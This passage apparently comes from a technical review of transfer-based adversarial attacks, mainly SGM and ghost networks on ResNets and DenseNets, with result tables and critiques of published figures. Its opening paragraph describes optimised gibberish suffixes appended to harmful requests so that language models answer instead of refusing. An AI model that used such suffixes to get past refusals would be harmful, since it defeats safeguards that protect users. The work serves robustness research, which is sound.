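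Experiments on language models suggest the same thing. The attack appends a string of seemingly meaningless text to a harmful request, to get the model to answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues used Vicuna-7B as the surrogate throughout and tried two values of γ. When they optimised the string for a single request, 0.6 gave higher success rates than 0.8 on all four targets. When they optimised one string for 25 requests and tried it on new ones, 0.8 was better on all four. On MPT-7B, a γ of 0.6 then did worse than no decay (2.0 per cent against 8.5). Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the reversal appears on all four targets.

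The perturbation limit ε seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues kept γ at 0.6 while varying ε from 4 to 16 and found a fairly steady relative improvement over PGD, so an attacker can probably keep the same γ for smaller perturbations.

### Why very small values fail

In the sweeps, transfer starts to fall well before the gradient through the branches disappears. Wu and colleagues explain that decay focuses the attack on low-level information, which transfers better, but that the attack also needs some of the high-level information that separates classes. The sweeps locate the best γ but do not measure which kind of information the remaining gradient contains.

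The network's structure provides a more concrete reason. In the standard ResNet-152, the averaging step before the classifier sends the same gradient back to all 49 positions of the final feature map. Each projection that halves the resolution reads only every second row and column of its input, so it passes the gradient back to only one position in four. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the gradient of the path of length 0 is therefore nonzero only in 49 separate patches of at most 11 by 11 pixels, which together cover about a tenth of the image.

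Even inside the patches, this gradient contains little information about the particular picture. The picture affects it only through the surrogate's class probabilities and through the ReLUs and early pooling step, which pass some values and block others.

At γ = 0, a sign step would therefore leave about nine-tenths of the pixels unchanged. At a very small positive γ, it would move nearly all of them by the full step size, because the sign function discards the gradient's magnitude. But each pixel's direction would come from the shortest paths that reach it, with almost no influence from paths through several successive branches, which compute much of what the surrogate uses to distinguish classes.

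Transformers have a similar limit. Wang and colleagues gave the attention layers of a vision transformer their own decay factor and found that discarding the gradient through those layers made adversarial examples transfer less well than those from the ordinary attack.

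## Transfer results on ResNets and DenseNets

Wu and colleagues ran the ResNet-18 experiment that led to SGM on 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16. Among the gradient paths they tried through the last three blocks, skipping the last two residual branches worked best, raising the transfer success rate on VGG19 from 52.52 to 62.10 per cent. The path through all three branches was the worst, and success rates fell more steeply wherever the gradient passed through a residual branch instead of the skip connection.

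With 5,000 pictures, the sampling error of a rate near 50 per cent is about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain a rise of almost ten. But the experiment used one surrogate and one target and altered only the blocks nearest the output, so it doesn't show whether residual branches in general make a gradient transfer less well or only the late ones do. The main experiments of the 2020 study tested SGM, which weakens every branch, on more networks.

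### The 2020 study

Wu and colleagues first compared ten-step PGD with SGM on eight surrogates, with γ at 0.5 for all of them and Inception-v3 as the target. They again used 5,000 photographs and an ε of 16, and averaged five runs with different random seeds. These are the transfer success rates, in per cent:

| Surrogate | PGD | SGM, γ = 0.5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23 | 28.92 | 5.69 |
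| ResNet-34 | 24.38 | 43.43 | 19.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80 | 36.71 | 13.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.98 | 38.38 | 15.40 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56 | 44.84 | 18.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.71 | 57.38 | 26.67 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.90 | 60.45 | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01 | 65.48 | 29.47 |

SGM improved transfer from all eight surrogates, with the smallest gain from ResNet-18 and the largest from the DenseNets. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer increases with the number of skip connections. The standard deviation over the five runs was below 1 point in every case.

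For their comparison with other attacks, they lowered γ to 0.2 for ResNets and kept 0.5 for DenseNets. The results on four of their targets, in per cent, were:

| Surrogate and attack | VGG19 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, PGD | 45.0 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-152, momentum (MI) | 65.4 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-152, diverse inputs (DI) | 74.0 | 57.5 | 54.0 | 43.5 |
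| ResNet-152, SGM | 79.9 | 61.8 | 57.2 | 45.4 |
| DenseNet-201, PGD | 57.6 | 39.8 | 36.0 | 25.9 |
| DenseNet-201, momentum (MI) | 75.1 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 50.1 |
| DenseNet-201, diverse inputs (DI) | 78.1 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 49.0 |
| DenseNet-201, SGM | 82.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

SGM has a large lead over PGD but a modest one over the better of MI and DI. Across the six targets other than the surrogate, this smaller lead ranges from 1.4 to 5.9 points when the surrogate is ResNet-152 and from 2.6 to 8.5 points when it is DenseNet-201.

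SGM can also be combined with MI and DI, since they don't change how paths are weighted. With DenseNet-201 as the source model, adding SGM to MI raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 59.6 to 81.5 per cent. MI and DI without SGM reached 76.7 per cent, well above SGM alone, and all three together reached 85.7 per cent. Across the six targets, adding SGM to MI and DI raised the success rate by about 6 to 10 percentage points. An attacker who already uses MI and DI therefore gains less from SGM than the comparison with PGD suggests.

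### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by including adversarial examples in its training data. Wu and colleagues tried SGM on three networks from the Inception family that had learned from examples made on several other networks, a procedure called ensemble adversarial training. They used 20 steps instead of ten. They also attacked three surrogates at once (ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201). On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success rates in per cent were:

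| Surrogate | PGD | MI | DI | SGM | TI | TI and SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 12.5 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 45.4 | 52.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.2 | 31.8 | 34.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| All three surrogates | 37.6 | 54.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 75.0 | 87.7 |

TI, which blurs the gradient, transfers better than SGM when each is used alone, and combining them works best. The order is the same on the other two adversarially trained targets. Only the results for the two attacks that use TI support Wu and colleagues' remark that ResNet-152 is the better surrogate against these targets, the reverse of what they found on ordinary ones. PGD, MI, DI and SGM all transfer better from DenseNet-201.

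Attacking three surrogates at once works well against ordinary targets even without SGM. Plain PGD on the three networks fooled the standard Inception-v3 with 66.0 per cent of its examples, about the same as SGM on DenseNet-201 alone. SGM also loses its lead over DI in this setting. On Inception-v4, DI scored 85.0 per cent and SGM 83.0 per cent, while the two combined reached 89.6 per cent.

### The extended study

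Wang and colleagues later tested 35 attacks with and without SGM, including four that work only on transformers. For ResNet-50 they used ten steps, an ε of 16 and a γ of 0.6, and they included targets that combine attention with convolutions, such as ConViT-B. The table shows transfer success rates in per cent, first without SGM and then with it:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | SENet-154 | Inception-v4 | ConViT-B |
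|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 45.5 → 57.1 | 35.5 → 43.7 | 10.4 → 16.1 |
| DI | 49.8 → 65.4 | 42.2 → 55.7 | 9.2 → 17.1 |
| GRA | 63.5 → 75.8 | 60.3 → 69.2 | 21.0 → 33.3 |
| BSR | 81.6 → 90.7 | 63.7 → 75.7 | 14.4 → 26.4 |
| AITL | 89.3 → 93.8 | 89.8 → 93.5 | 39.2 → 52.2 |

GRA averages gradients from points around the current image, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and AITL uses a trained network to choose transformations for each image. SGM still raises the success rates of these stronger attacks, although the gain is smaller where the rate is already near 90 per cent. It also helps more than Masking Unimportant Parameters (MUP), an add-on that leaves less important parameters out of backpropagation. With MI on SENet-154, MUP raised the success rate from 45.5 to 52.1 per cent.

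One reported figure for plain PGD is almost certainly wrong. PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 54.54 per cent of the time without SGM and 99.98 per cent of the time with it (standard deviation 0.00). The second figure looks like a white-box result. Even BSR, a far stronger attack, reached only 98.79 per cent on that target with SGM.

Without SGM, PI, a momentum variant, scored within half a point of PGD on all ten targets, so the two should behave similarly with SGM. But PI with SGM fooled ResNet-152 only 70.34 per cent of the time. PGD with SGM also scored lower than PI with SGM on the two VGG networks and higher on the other seven targets. In the 2020 study, deeper surrogates tended to transfer better to deep targets and shallower ones better to VGG19. Both anomalies would therefore make sense if Wang and colleagues had accidentally used ResNet-152 as the surrogate for PGD with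 SGM. If so, PI's results give the better estimate of how much SGM adds to a plain iterated attack on ResNet-50. Adding SGM raised PI's success rate on SENet-154 from 18.2 to 29.5 per cent, whereas PGD's reported rate rose from 17.8 to 37.9.

Wang and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception-v3 together, with γ set to 0.8. SGM raised PGD's success rate on SENet-154 from 52.3 to 68.0 per cent. Adding SGM to SIA, an attack that transforms separate blocks of the image in different ways, raised the success rate on ConViT-B from 22.4 to 32.6 per cent, but on Inception-v4 only from 90.6 to 90.8 per cent.

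Their own example shows a larger gain. With SGM, MFAA, which targets the internal features that several layers mark as important, rose from 61.7 to 90.3 per cent on SENet-154. But MFAA without SGM had scored 67.9 per cent with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, so adding two more surrogates had lowered its score. Much of the gain from SGM may come from this unusually weak baseline.

#### Targeted attacks

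In a targeted attack, the target model must give a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. This is much harder, and Wang and colleagues ran 300 steps instead of ten, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With Logit, an attack that directly raises the surrogate's score for the chosen label, SGM increased the success rate from 47.3 to 65.9 per cent on SENet-154 and from 3.4 to 10.8 per cent on ConViT-B. The gain was smaller with CFM, a stronger attack that mixes in features from unaltered pictures. Its success rate on SENet-154 rose from 76.7 to 78.4 per cent.

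The paper's table shows SGM raising CFM's success rate on ConViT-B from 23.46 to 32.18 per cent, whereas the accompanying text gives a rise from 39.02 to 47.10 per cent. The gain is between 8 and 9 points in both cases, but the actual success rates are uncertain.

#### Other defences

Wang and colleagues also tried five attacks on six defended classifiers, three of which had been trained with different forms of adversarial training (Fast-AT, CFA and RA). SGM raised success rates against these three by 0.5 to 4.2 points, but no attack succeeded more than about 25 per cent of the time. The much higher rates in the 2020 study may partly reflect weaker defences, since ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial examples made on other networks, while standard adversarial training keeps making new ones on the network being trained.

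Against CFA, which calibrates adversarial training separately for each class, PGD and SMI-FRSM both score 8.77 per cent without SGM and 10.98 per cent with it, with identical standard deviations. This is probably a copying error, because SMI-FRSM is a much stronger attack and its results differ from PGD's on all the other defences.

SGM helped more against HGD, a network that removes noise from the picture before classification. It raised the success rate of RFA, an attack that uses a slightly robust surrogate, from 23.5 to 40.4 per cent. Against randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture, SGM usually added only about one percentage point. Without SGM, all five attacks scored between 59 and 68 per cent against this defence, even though they differ greatly in strength elsewhere. The smoothed classifier may well misclassify many of these pictures without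 any attack, which would make the success rates a poor measure of the attacks.

### Perturbation size

All these attacks obey the same limit on how much each pixel value can change, but some use more of it than others. Wu and colleagues report a root mean square change, a kind of average over all pixel values, of 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI. SGM's perturbations are therefore about 23 per cent larger than PGD's, which could explain some of SGM's extra transfer.

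Wu and colleagues accept that the size of the perturbation affects transfer. An earlier optimisation-based attack on ResNet-152, by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, fooled VGG16 81 per cent of the time, more than the baselines in Wu's paper achieved on VGG19. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier attack having no limit on the change to individual pixels and a root mean square change of 22.83.

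SGM's perturbations are larger than PGD's because its steps cancel each other less. PGD takes ten steps of 2 units. If it started from the original image and moved each pixel value up or down at random, the root mean square change would be 2√10, or about 6.3. This is almost exactly the value reported for PGD, so PGD evidently reverses many of its own changes. By the same calculation, SGM's value of 7.71 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.05 between any two steps, so its steps move a pixel value in the same direction slightly more often than PGD's do.

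Perturbation size alone doesn't determine how well an attack transfers. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full 16 units, but only 25.7 per cent of its examples from ResNet-152 fool Inception-v3. MI makes smaller changes and reaches 50.2 per cent, while SGM makes even smaller changes and reaches 57.2 per cent.

The one-step attacks are a better test because FGSM and one-step SGM both use the full perturbation limit, so their changes are practically the same size. Wu and colleagues found that SGM still transferred better to all the targets. On Inception-v3, the success rate rose from 25.7 to 29.4 per cent with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and from 31.2 to 37.9 per cent with DenseNet-201. The direction of SGM's perturbations, not just their size, must therefore affect how well they transfer.

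These one-step gains range from 1.2 to 8.7 points, whereas the ten-step gains range from 25 to 35. The size-matched comparison therefore shows that SGM finds a better direction, but not how much of the ten-step gain comes from that direction. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so by giving PGD slightly larger steps, about 2.45 units each by the calculation above, and comparing it with SGM at the same root mean square change.

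### Steps, tuning and targets

Without SGM, increasing the number of attack steps from one to ten hardly improves transfer from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, with the success rate rising from 25.7 to 26.6 per cent. With SGM, it rises from 29.4 to 57.2 per cent (using a γ of 0.5 for one step and 0.2 for ten). SGM's main benefit in these experiments is thus that further steps on the surrogate also help against the target, which a single-step comparison would mostly miss.

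Whether SGM beats the other attacks depends on γ. With γ at 0.5, 44.8 per cent of the examples SGM made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3, compared with 50.2 per cent for MI and 54.0 per cent for DI. SGM overtook both only at 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that value by sweeping γ on VGG19, SENet-154 and Inception-v3, which were also targets in the comparison, but left the other attacks at the settings from their original papers. Although an attacker could tune γ on another model, tuning on these targets gave SGM an advantage in the comparison.

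In the extended study, where γ was 0.6, the order is reversed. MI and DI each scored higher than PGD with SGM on every target except ResNet-152, where PGD with SGM has the suspicious 99.98 per cent. How well SGM performs on its own therefore depends on careful tuning, but adding it to MI or DI still helps at this less favourable setting.

The baselines in the 2020 study were not unusually weak. Wu and colleagues obtained 50.2 per cent for MI on Inception-v3. With a different version of ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues had reported 53.6 per cent and Xie and colleagues 50.1. The 2020 study's figure for DI also matches the one Xie and colleagues published, and its PGD was stronger.

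SGM evidently needs a suitable surrogate, but it makes little difference whether the target has skip connections. In the 2020 results, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the largest gain over PGD was 34.9 points on VGG19, which has no skip connections, and the smallest was 26.3 points on Inception-ResNet-v2, which has them. In the extended study, SGM added about 10 points to MI on VGG19 and 9 on DenseNet-201. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of transfer attacks on defended classifiers, describes SGM as giving limited improvements against models without skip connections, which the 2020 results contradict.

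The VGG19 results also rule out image resizing as the explanation for SGM's gains. Wu and colleagues made their examples at 224 by 224 pixels and enlarged them for the Inception targets, which could have favoured perturbations that survive resizing. VGG19 takes images at the original size, and SGM's gain on it was at least as large.

### Newer attacks and independent tests

The extended study isn't an independent replication, because Yisen Wang, Dongxian Wu and Xingjun Ma worked on both papers. A separate group, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under common settings. They made untargeted examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 pictures, with an ε of 16 and ten steps of 1.6 units, and tested them on eight ordinary networks (including the surrogate) and five defences.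 The following results, in per cent, show how far the field has moved since 2020:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Swin, a vision transformer | Average over all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 17.7 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| MI | 37.4 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| DI | 57.1 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| BSR | 90.8 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| MEF | 91.4 | 88.3 | 77.5 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 96.3 | 91.2 |

DI in this table includes momentum. MEF searches for regions where the surrogate's loss stays high even if the image changes slightly, and OPS averages gradients over many random perturbations and transformations of the image. MI and DI, two of SGM's main competitors in 2020, now perform far worse than the best attacks.

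SGM with momentum is also far behind newer attacks. In the extended study, 57.1 per cent of its examples fooled SENet-154 and 43.7 per cent fooled Inception-v4, while BSR without SGM reached 81.6 and 63.7 per cent. BSR itself scores below MEF and OPS in the 2026 benchmark. A γ of 0.2 would probably have helped SGM on ResNet-50, but it would have to add more than 20 points on SENet-154 to match BSR. Wu and colleagues could fairly call their combination of SGM with MI and DI state of the art in 2020, but it no longer is.

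A more exact ranking across the two studies would be unreliable, because even the same attack scores differently in each. MI examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG16 71.3 per cent of the time in the extended study but 57.9 per cent in the benchmark. This 13-point gap is larger than most of the gains that SGM added to MI in the extended study. The studies used different images and step sizes, and perhaps differently trained copies of the networks.

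The benchmark also casts doubt on one set of results in the extended study. FIA and NAA are different attacks on a network's internal features, and Wang, Ge and colleagues found that 71.2 per cent of FIA's examples fooled VGG-16, compared with 61.6 per cent of NAA's. In the extended study, the two attacks' success rates differ by at most 0.4 percentage points on all ten targets, both with and without SGM. Both sets of figures may come from the same attack, in which case the 35 attacks include one fewer independent test.

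Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that unfair comparisons are common. In their tests, several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an earlier attack that corrects each gradient using others from nearby points. VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7 per cent, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3 and 39.9. They also found that researchers often compared attacks that transform the picture with weaker ones that only change the gradient. SGM's 2020 comparison with DI avoids this fault, because DI was then one of the strongest attacks that transform the picture.

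Success rates also don't measure how much computation an attack needs. BSR and OPS compute gradients for many altered copies of the picture at every step, while SGM adds almost no computation to one backward pass. The 2026 benchmark also doesn't combine attacks from different categories, although SGM's results are most consistent when it is added to other attacks. In the extended study, adding SGM raised BSR's success rate on ConViT-B from 14.4 to 26.4 per cent. SGM might also help OPS, though mainly against defended models, because OPS already fools Inception-v3 with 98.7 per cent of its examples but an adversarially trained network with only 60.9 per cent.

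## Ghost networks and random changes to skip connections

SGM takes one trained network and weights its gradient in the same way at every step. More than a year earlier, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2018) had proposed an attack that randomly changes the network itself. Li and colleagues wanted the benefit of attacking many surrogates at once without having to train each one. An attacker can make any number of ghost networks, which are randomly altered copies of one trained network. Li and colleagues call the alteration erosion and use one kind for networks with skip connections and another for networks without.

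### Two kinds of erosion

Dropout erosion is for networks without skip connections, such as Inception-v3. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. Engineers normally use it during training, to prevent overfitting, and often only in the last layers. Li and colleagues insert it into every block of a network that has already finished training. If a layer would normally compute f(x), the eroded layer computes

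f( r ∗ x / (1 − Λ) )

The list r contains ones and zeros, with one entry for each value in x, and ∗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each entry of r is 0 with probability Λ, the magnitude of erosion. Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average input to f the same. The gradient passes back only through the values that r does not set to zero.

Skip connection erosion is for residual networks. It multiplies the skip connection of each block by a random number λ:

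z′ = λz + f(z)

Li and colleagues draw a separate λ for each block from the uniform distribution on [1 − Λ, 1 + Λ]. Each λ scales the whole array z, and the residual branch keeps its learned parameters. They add the multipliers only after training the network with ordinary skip connections, because a network trained with altered skip connections may not learn well.

A larger Λ makes the ghost networks more varied but less accurate. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set and chose the Λ at which it had dropped by about 10 per cent. With skip connection erosion, Λ was 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101, 0.12 for ResNet-152 and 0.08 for Inception-ResNet-v2. With dropout erosion, it was 0.006 for Inception-v3 and 0.012 for Inception-v4. Unlike tuning γ for SGM, choosing Λ this way doesn't require a second model.

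Li and colleagues also checked whether ghost networks differ enough from each other to be useful. They made three ghost networks from one ResNet-50 and compared their class probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. They then did the same for three separately trained ResNet-50s. The ghost networks differed from each other at least about as much as the trained networks did. But this measure counts any disagreement, including errors caused by erosion, so it doesn't show that ghost networks vary in the same way as separately trained ones.

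### A new ghost network at each step

A standard ensemble attack feeds the image to several networks at each step and combines their outputs or gradients. With ten networks and ten steps, this takes 100 forward and backward passes. Li and colleagues avoid most of this work with what they call a longitudinal ensemble. Each step of the attack on a residual network goes as follows:

1. Draw a new λ for every block.
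2. Run the current image forward through the resulting ghost network and compute the loss.
3. Send the gradient back through the same ghost network.
4. Change the image by one small step, as in BIM or MI, and keep the total change within ε.
5. Discard the multipliers.

Ten steps therefore use ten different ghost networks but need only ten forward and backward passes, as many as the ordinary attack. The attacker doesn't store any extra networks either, because a ghost network for ResNet-152 consists of the base network and 50 random numbers.

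The attack's steps add up on the image, so directions that raise the loss of most ghost networks accumulate, while directions that raise the loss of only one tend to cancel. A standard ensemble attack does the same averaging within each step.

Switching networks between steps also saves time when the networks are separately trained. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) compares an ordinary ensemble of four ResNet surrogates with an attack that uses a changing selection of them. The full ensemble had an average success rate of 80.0 per cent over eight targets. Using only two networks at each step lowered the rate to 78.1 per cent and cut the attack time from 1.9 minutes to 1.2.

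### Separating erosion from ensembling

Li and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all nine of their networks classified correctly. They took ten steps of 1 unit each and set ε to 8, half the usual limit in studies of SGM, so the success rates are not comparable with those for SGM above. They first compared five attacks that all start from a single trained network:

| Attack | Networks per step | Different networks in all | Backward passes | Transfer |
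|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 1 | 1 | 10 | Baseline |
| One ghost network throughout | 1 | 1 | 10 | Below the baseline |
| New ghost network at each step | 1 | 10 | 10 | Above the baseline in most settings |
| Same ten ghost networks at each step | 10 | 10 | 100 | Higher |
| Ten new ghost networks at each step | 10 | 100 | 100 | Highest |

The second row shows the effect of erosion alone. A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the network it came from, which Li and colleagues attribute to the ghost network's lower accuracy. The second and third attacks use the same amount of erosion and computation, so the third attack's improvement over the second comes entirely from changing the ghost network at each step.

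Similarly, replacing each of three separately trained ResNet-50s with a single ghost network made transfer worse. But when Li and colleagues used momentum, 30 ghost networks made from one ResNet-50 beat the three trained networks by an average of 6.70 percentage points across the test models. They conclude that the number of different networks matters for transfer, and that training them separately is less necessary.

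Separate training still has some value. The best attack in this comparison also used 30 ghost networks, but made them from all three trained ResNet-50s instead of just one.

Ghost networks also improved attacks on surrogates of different architectures. Li and colleagues attacked five of six ordinary networks together and used the sixth as the target, with skip connection erosion on the residual networks and dropout erosion on the others. The transfer success rates, in per cent, included:

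| Target | BIM | BIM with ghost networks | MI | MI with ghost networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.1 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 87.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 67.9 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 60.0 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 82.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 50.9 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 |

With all six networks as surrogates, ghost networks raised MI's success rate on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 30.0 to 39.6 per cent. Erosion therefore still helps when the surrogates are already varied, but this comparison does not measure how much each kind of erosion contributes.

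Li and colleagues also added ghost networks to the attack that won a 2017 NeurIPS competition. That attack already used eight surrogates, and adding ghost networks raised its average success rate against the three best defences from 33.6 to 39.6 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from two defences. Against the third, a network that first removes noise from the image, the rate rose only from 13.6 to 14.8 per cent.

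### How erosion differs from SGM

Both attacks change the balance between skip connections and residual branches, but SGM does so only in the backward pass, while erosion also changes the forward pass. A ghost network's features and class probabilities therefore differ from those of its base network, and so the derivatives J of its residual branches differ too.

Erosion also applies its multipliers to the skip connections instead of the residual branches. For two blocks, the gradient of a ghost network contains the factor

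(λ₂ + J₂)(λ₁ + J₁) = λ₂λ₁ + λ₂J₁ + J₂λ₁ + J₂J₁

A path gains one multiplier for each skip connection it goes through. The path of length 0 therefore has L multipliers, and the path through every residual branch has none. Under SGM, a path instead gains a factor of γ for each residual branch it goes through.

This second difference matters less than it seems to for a sign step, because enlarging the gradient through a skip connection gives the same direction as shrinking it through the branch. Each λ corresponds to a decay factor of 1/λ for one block. In the erosion Li and colleagues use for ResNet-152, λ lies between 0.88 and 1.12, so 1/λ lies between about 0.89 and 1.14, far from the weights at which SGM works best. To match SGM at γ = 0.2, every λ would have to be 5.

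Erosion differs from SGM mainly in that it is random. SGM favours the skip connection in every block at every step, whereas some ghost networks give the skip connections more weight than usual and others give them less. The multipliers in erosion are independent and average 1, so every path would keep its ordinary weight on average if the J's stayed fixed.

#### How the multipliers combine over many blocks

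A single multiplier changes little, but the path of length 0 collects one at every block. A uniform variable on [1 − Λ, 1 + Λ] has a mean of 1 and a variance of Λ²/3, so the mean of λ² is 1 + Λ²/3. Because the multipliers are independent, the mean of the squared product over L blocks is (1 + Λ²/3)^L. The product itself has a mean of 1, which gives

relative variance = (1 + Λ²/3)^L − 1

The standard deviation is the square root of this. With the values of Λ that Li and colleagues chose, the results are:

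| Surrogate | Residual blocks | Λ | Relative variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Li and colleagues chose each Λ by its effect on accuracy, but their choices also give nearly the same total spread at all three depths. With a Λ of 0.22, the standard deviation for ResNet-152 would have been about 1.11, more than twice its actual value. This is why a deeper network tolerates less erosion per block.

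For ResNet-152, the product lies between about 0.54 and 1.45 in roughly two-thirds of the draws. In the forward pass, this product scales the signal from the stem to the classifier through the skip connections alone. The output of an early branch passes through nearly as many multipliers before it reaches the classifier, while the output of the last branch passes through none.

The effect on the direction of the gradient is smaller, because a factor common to all paths doesn't change any signs. Once that factor is removed, the weight of a path through 10 of the 50 branches varies by only about 22 per cent. Much of the variety among ghost networks may therefore come from the altered forward pass, which changes the J's.

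### Variety or a special role for skip connections

Erosion doesn't favour the skip connections on average, so it could improve transfer simply by varying the surrogate, which would make the attack overfit less to any one network. This could happen even if skip connections carried no directions that other models share. In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attribute the gain to weaker interactions between the changes in different parts of the image. The success of ghost networks is therefore not by itself evidence for the claim behind SGM that gradients through skip connections transfer better.

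An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to change the bias while keeping the amount of randomness constant. An attacker could leave the forward pass alone and multiply the gradient through each residual branch by a random factor, redrawn at every step. The attack would have three versions, with average factors below 1, equal to 1 and above 1, and the same relative spread in each. If skip connections carry more of the shared directions, the first version should transfer best and the third worst. If only variety matters, all three should transfer about equally well. The perturbations would also need to be the same size, since SGM produces larger ones than PGD.

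Dropping branches at random is a simpler way to test the effect of variety. Keeping each branch in the backward pass with probability γ gives SGM's gradient on average, so comparing this attack with SGM would show what randomness adds when the average bias is the same. Dropping branches in the forward pass too would be impractical at γ = 0.2, because it would remove about 80% of them, far more than the ResNet in Veit and colleagues' branch-removal experiments could tolerate.

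Training can prepare a network for such losses. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) describes a procedure that randomly drops whole residual branches during training and leaves their skip connections in place. The probability of keeping a branch falls steadily from about 1 near the input to 0.5 at the last block. A network of 54 blocks thus trains with about 40 active on average, but uses all 54 afterwards. The procedure was designed to make training easier, but a network trained this way could probably also tolerate heavier erosion as a surrogate.

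A further control would apply dropout erosion and skip connection erosion to the same ResNet, with the same loss of accuracy. If dropout erosion worked as well, the skip connections would just be a convenient place to add randomness. Li and colleagues' main experiments can't test this because they use each kind of erosion on different architectures.

One later form of erosion biases residual blocks towards their skip connections, and its developers reported significantly better transfer. That fits the claim behind SGM, but a full test would also need to bias the blocks away from their skip connections.

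#### Both methods on the same surrogate

Wu and colleagues did not compare SGM with ghost networks. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tests both on the same ResNet-50, using 50 steps and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. It does not include the control described above, but one of its own surrogates provides variety without erosion.

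They made it by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate during a single training run, with added noise, and saving several versions of the network along the way. In this experiment the run had three cycles, with three saved networks in each, and lasted as long as the training of the single ResNet-50 they compared it with. The attack used one saved network at each step, as in a longitudinal ensemble, and left the skip connections unchanged. With a fixed limit on the change to each pixel value, the transfer success rates in per cent were:

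| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | MNASNet | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, BIM | 47.8 | 32.3 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 12.8 |
| One network, ghost networks | 67.0 | 46.7 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 17.7 |
| One network, SGM | 66.4 | 51.6 | 39.1 | 45.6 | 30.7 |
| Saved networks, BIM | 78.7 | 65.1 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 31.1 |
| Saved networks, ghost networks | 87.3 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 61.5 | 37.2 |
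| Saved networks, SGM | 81.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 71.7 | 52.2 |

The ResNet-50 target has the same architecture as the surrogate but was trained separately, and ResNeXt-50 has a closely related architecture. MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0 are smaller networks designed partly by automatic search.

Variety helps a great deal even without changes to the skip connections. Gubri and colleagues raised the success rate by 18 to 38 points by using saved networks instead of a single network. Some of this gain may come from the training method, which they also changed.

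SGM's gains vary more across targets than those of ghost networks. Ghost networks multiplied the single surrogate's success rate by about 1.4 on all five targets. SGM also multiplied it by about 1.4 on the ResNet-50 target, but by about 2 on MNASNet and 2.4 on EfficientNet-B0. If SGM only added variety, as erosion does, we would expect the two methods' gains to be more alike.

Adding SGM to the saved networks is more informative because the surrogate already varies. SGM's gain shrank from 15–20 points to less than 5 on ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121, but remained about 20 points on MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0. Ghost networks still added 9 to 11 points on the first three targets, so a ceiling on the success rate can't explain SGM's small gains there.

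Varying the surrogate can thus replace most of SGM's benefit on targets similar to the surrogate, but not on the two less similar ones. On those two, SGM's fixed weighting must contribute something that a varied surrogate doesn't, possibly directions that the skip connections share with other models. Gubri and colleagues did not match perturbation sizes, however, so larger changes to the image may also account for part of the gain.

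The ranking also depends on how the attack limits the perturbation. When Gubri and colleagues limited its overall size (the square root of the summed squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel value, ghost networks on the single surrogate beat SGM on the three similar targets. On ResNet-50, for example, ghost networks reached 78.8 per cent and SGM reached 65.6. SGM remained slightly ahead on MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0.

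With the saved networks, SGM then lowered the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 71.5 to 66.2 per cent but raised it on MNASNet from 60.1 to 71.7. One possible reason for SGM's weaker results under this limit is that the attack no longer uses only the signs of the gradient. Decay makes the gradient uneven across the image because the shortest paths reach only some of the pixels, and the attack now concentrates its changes where the gradient is largest.

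## Searching for path weights and adding artificial skips

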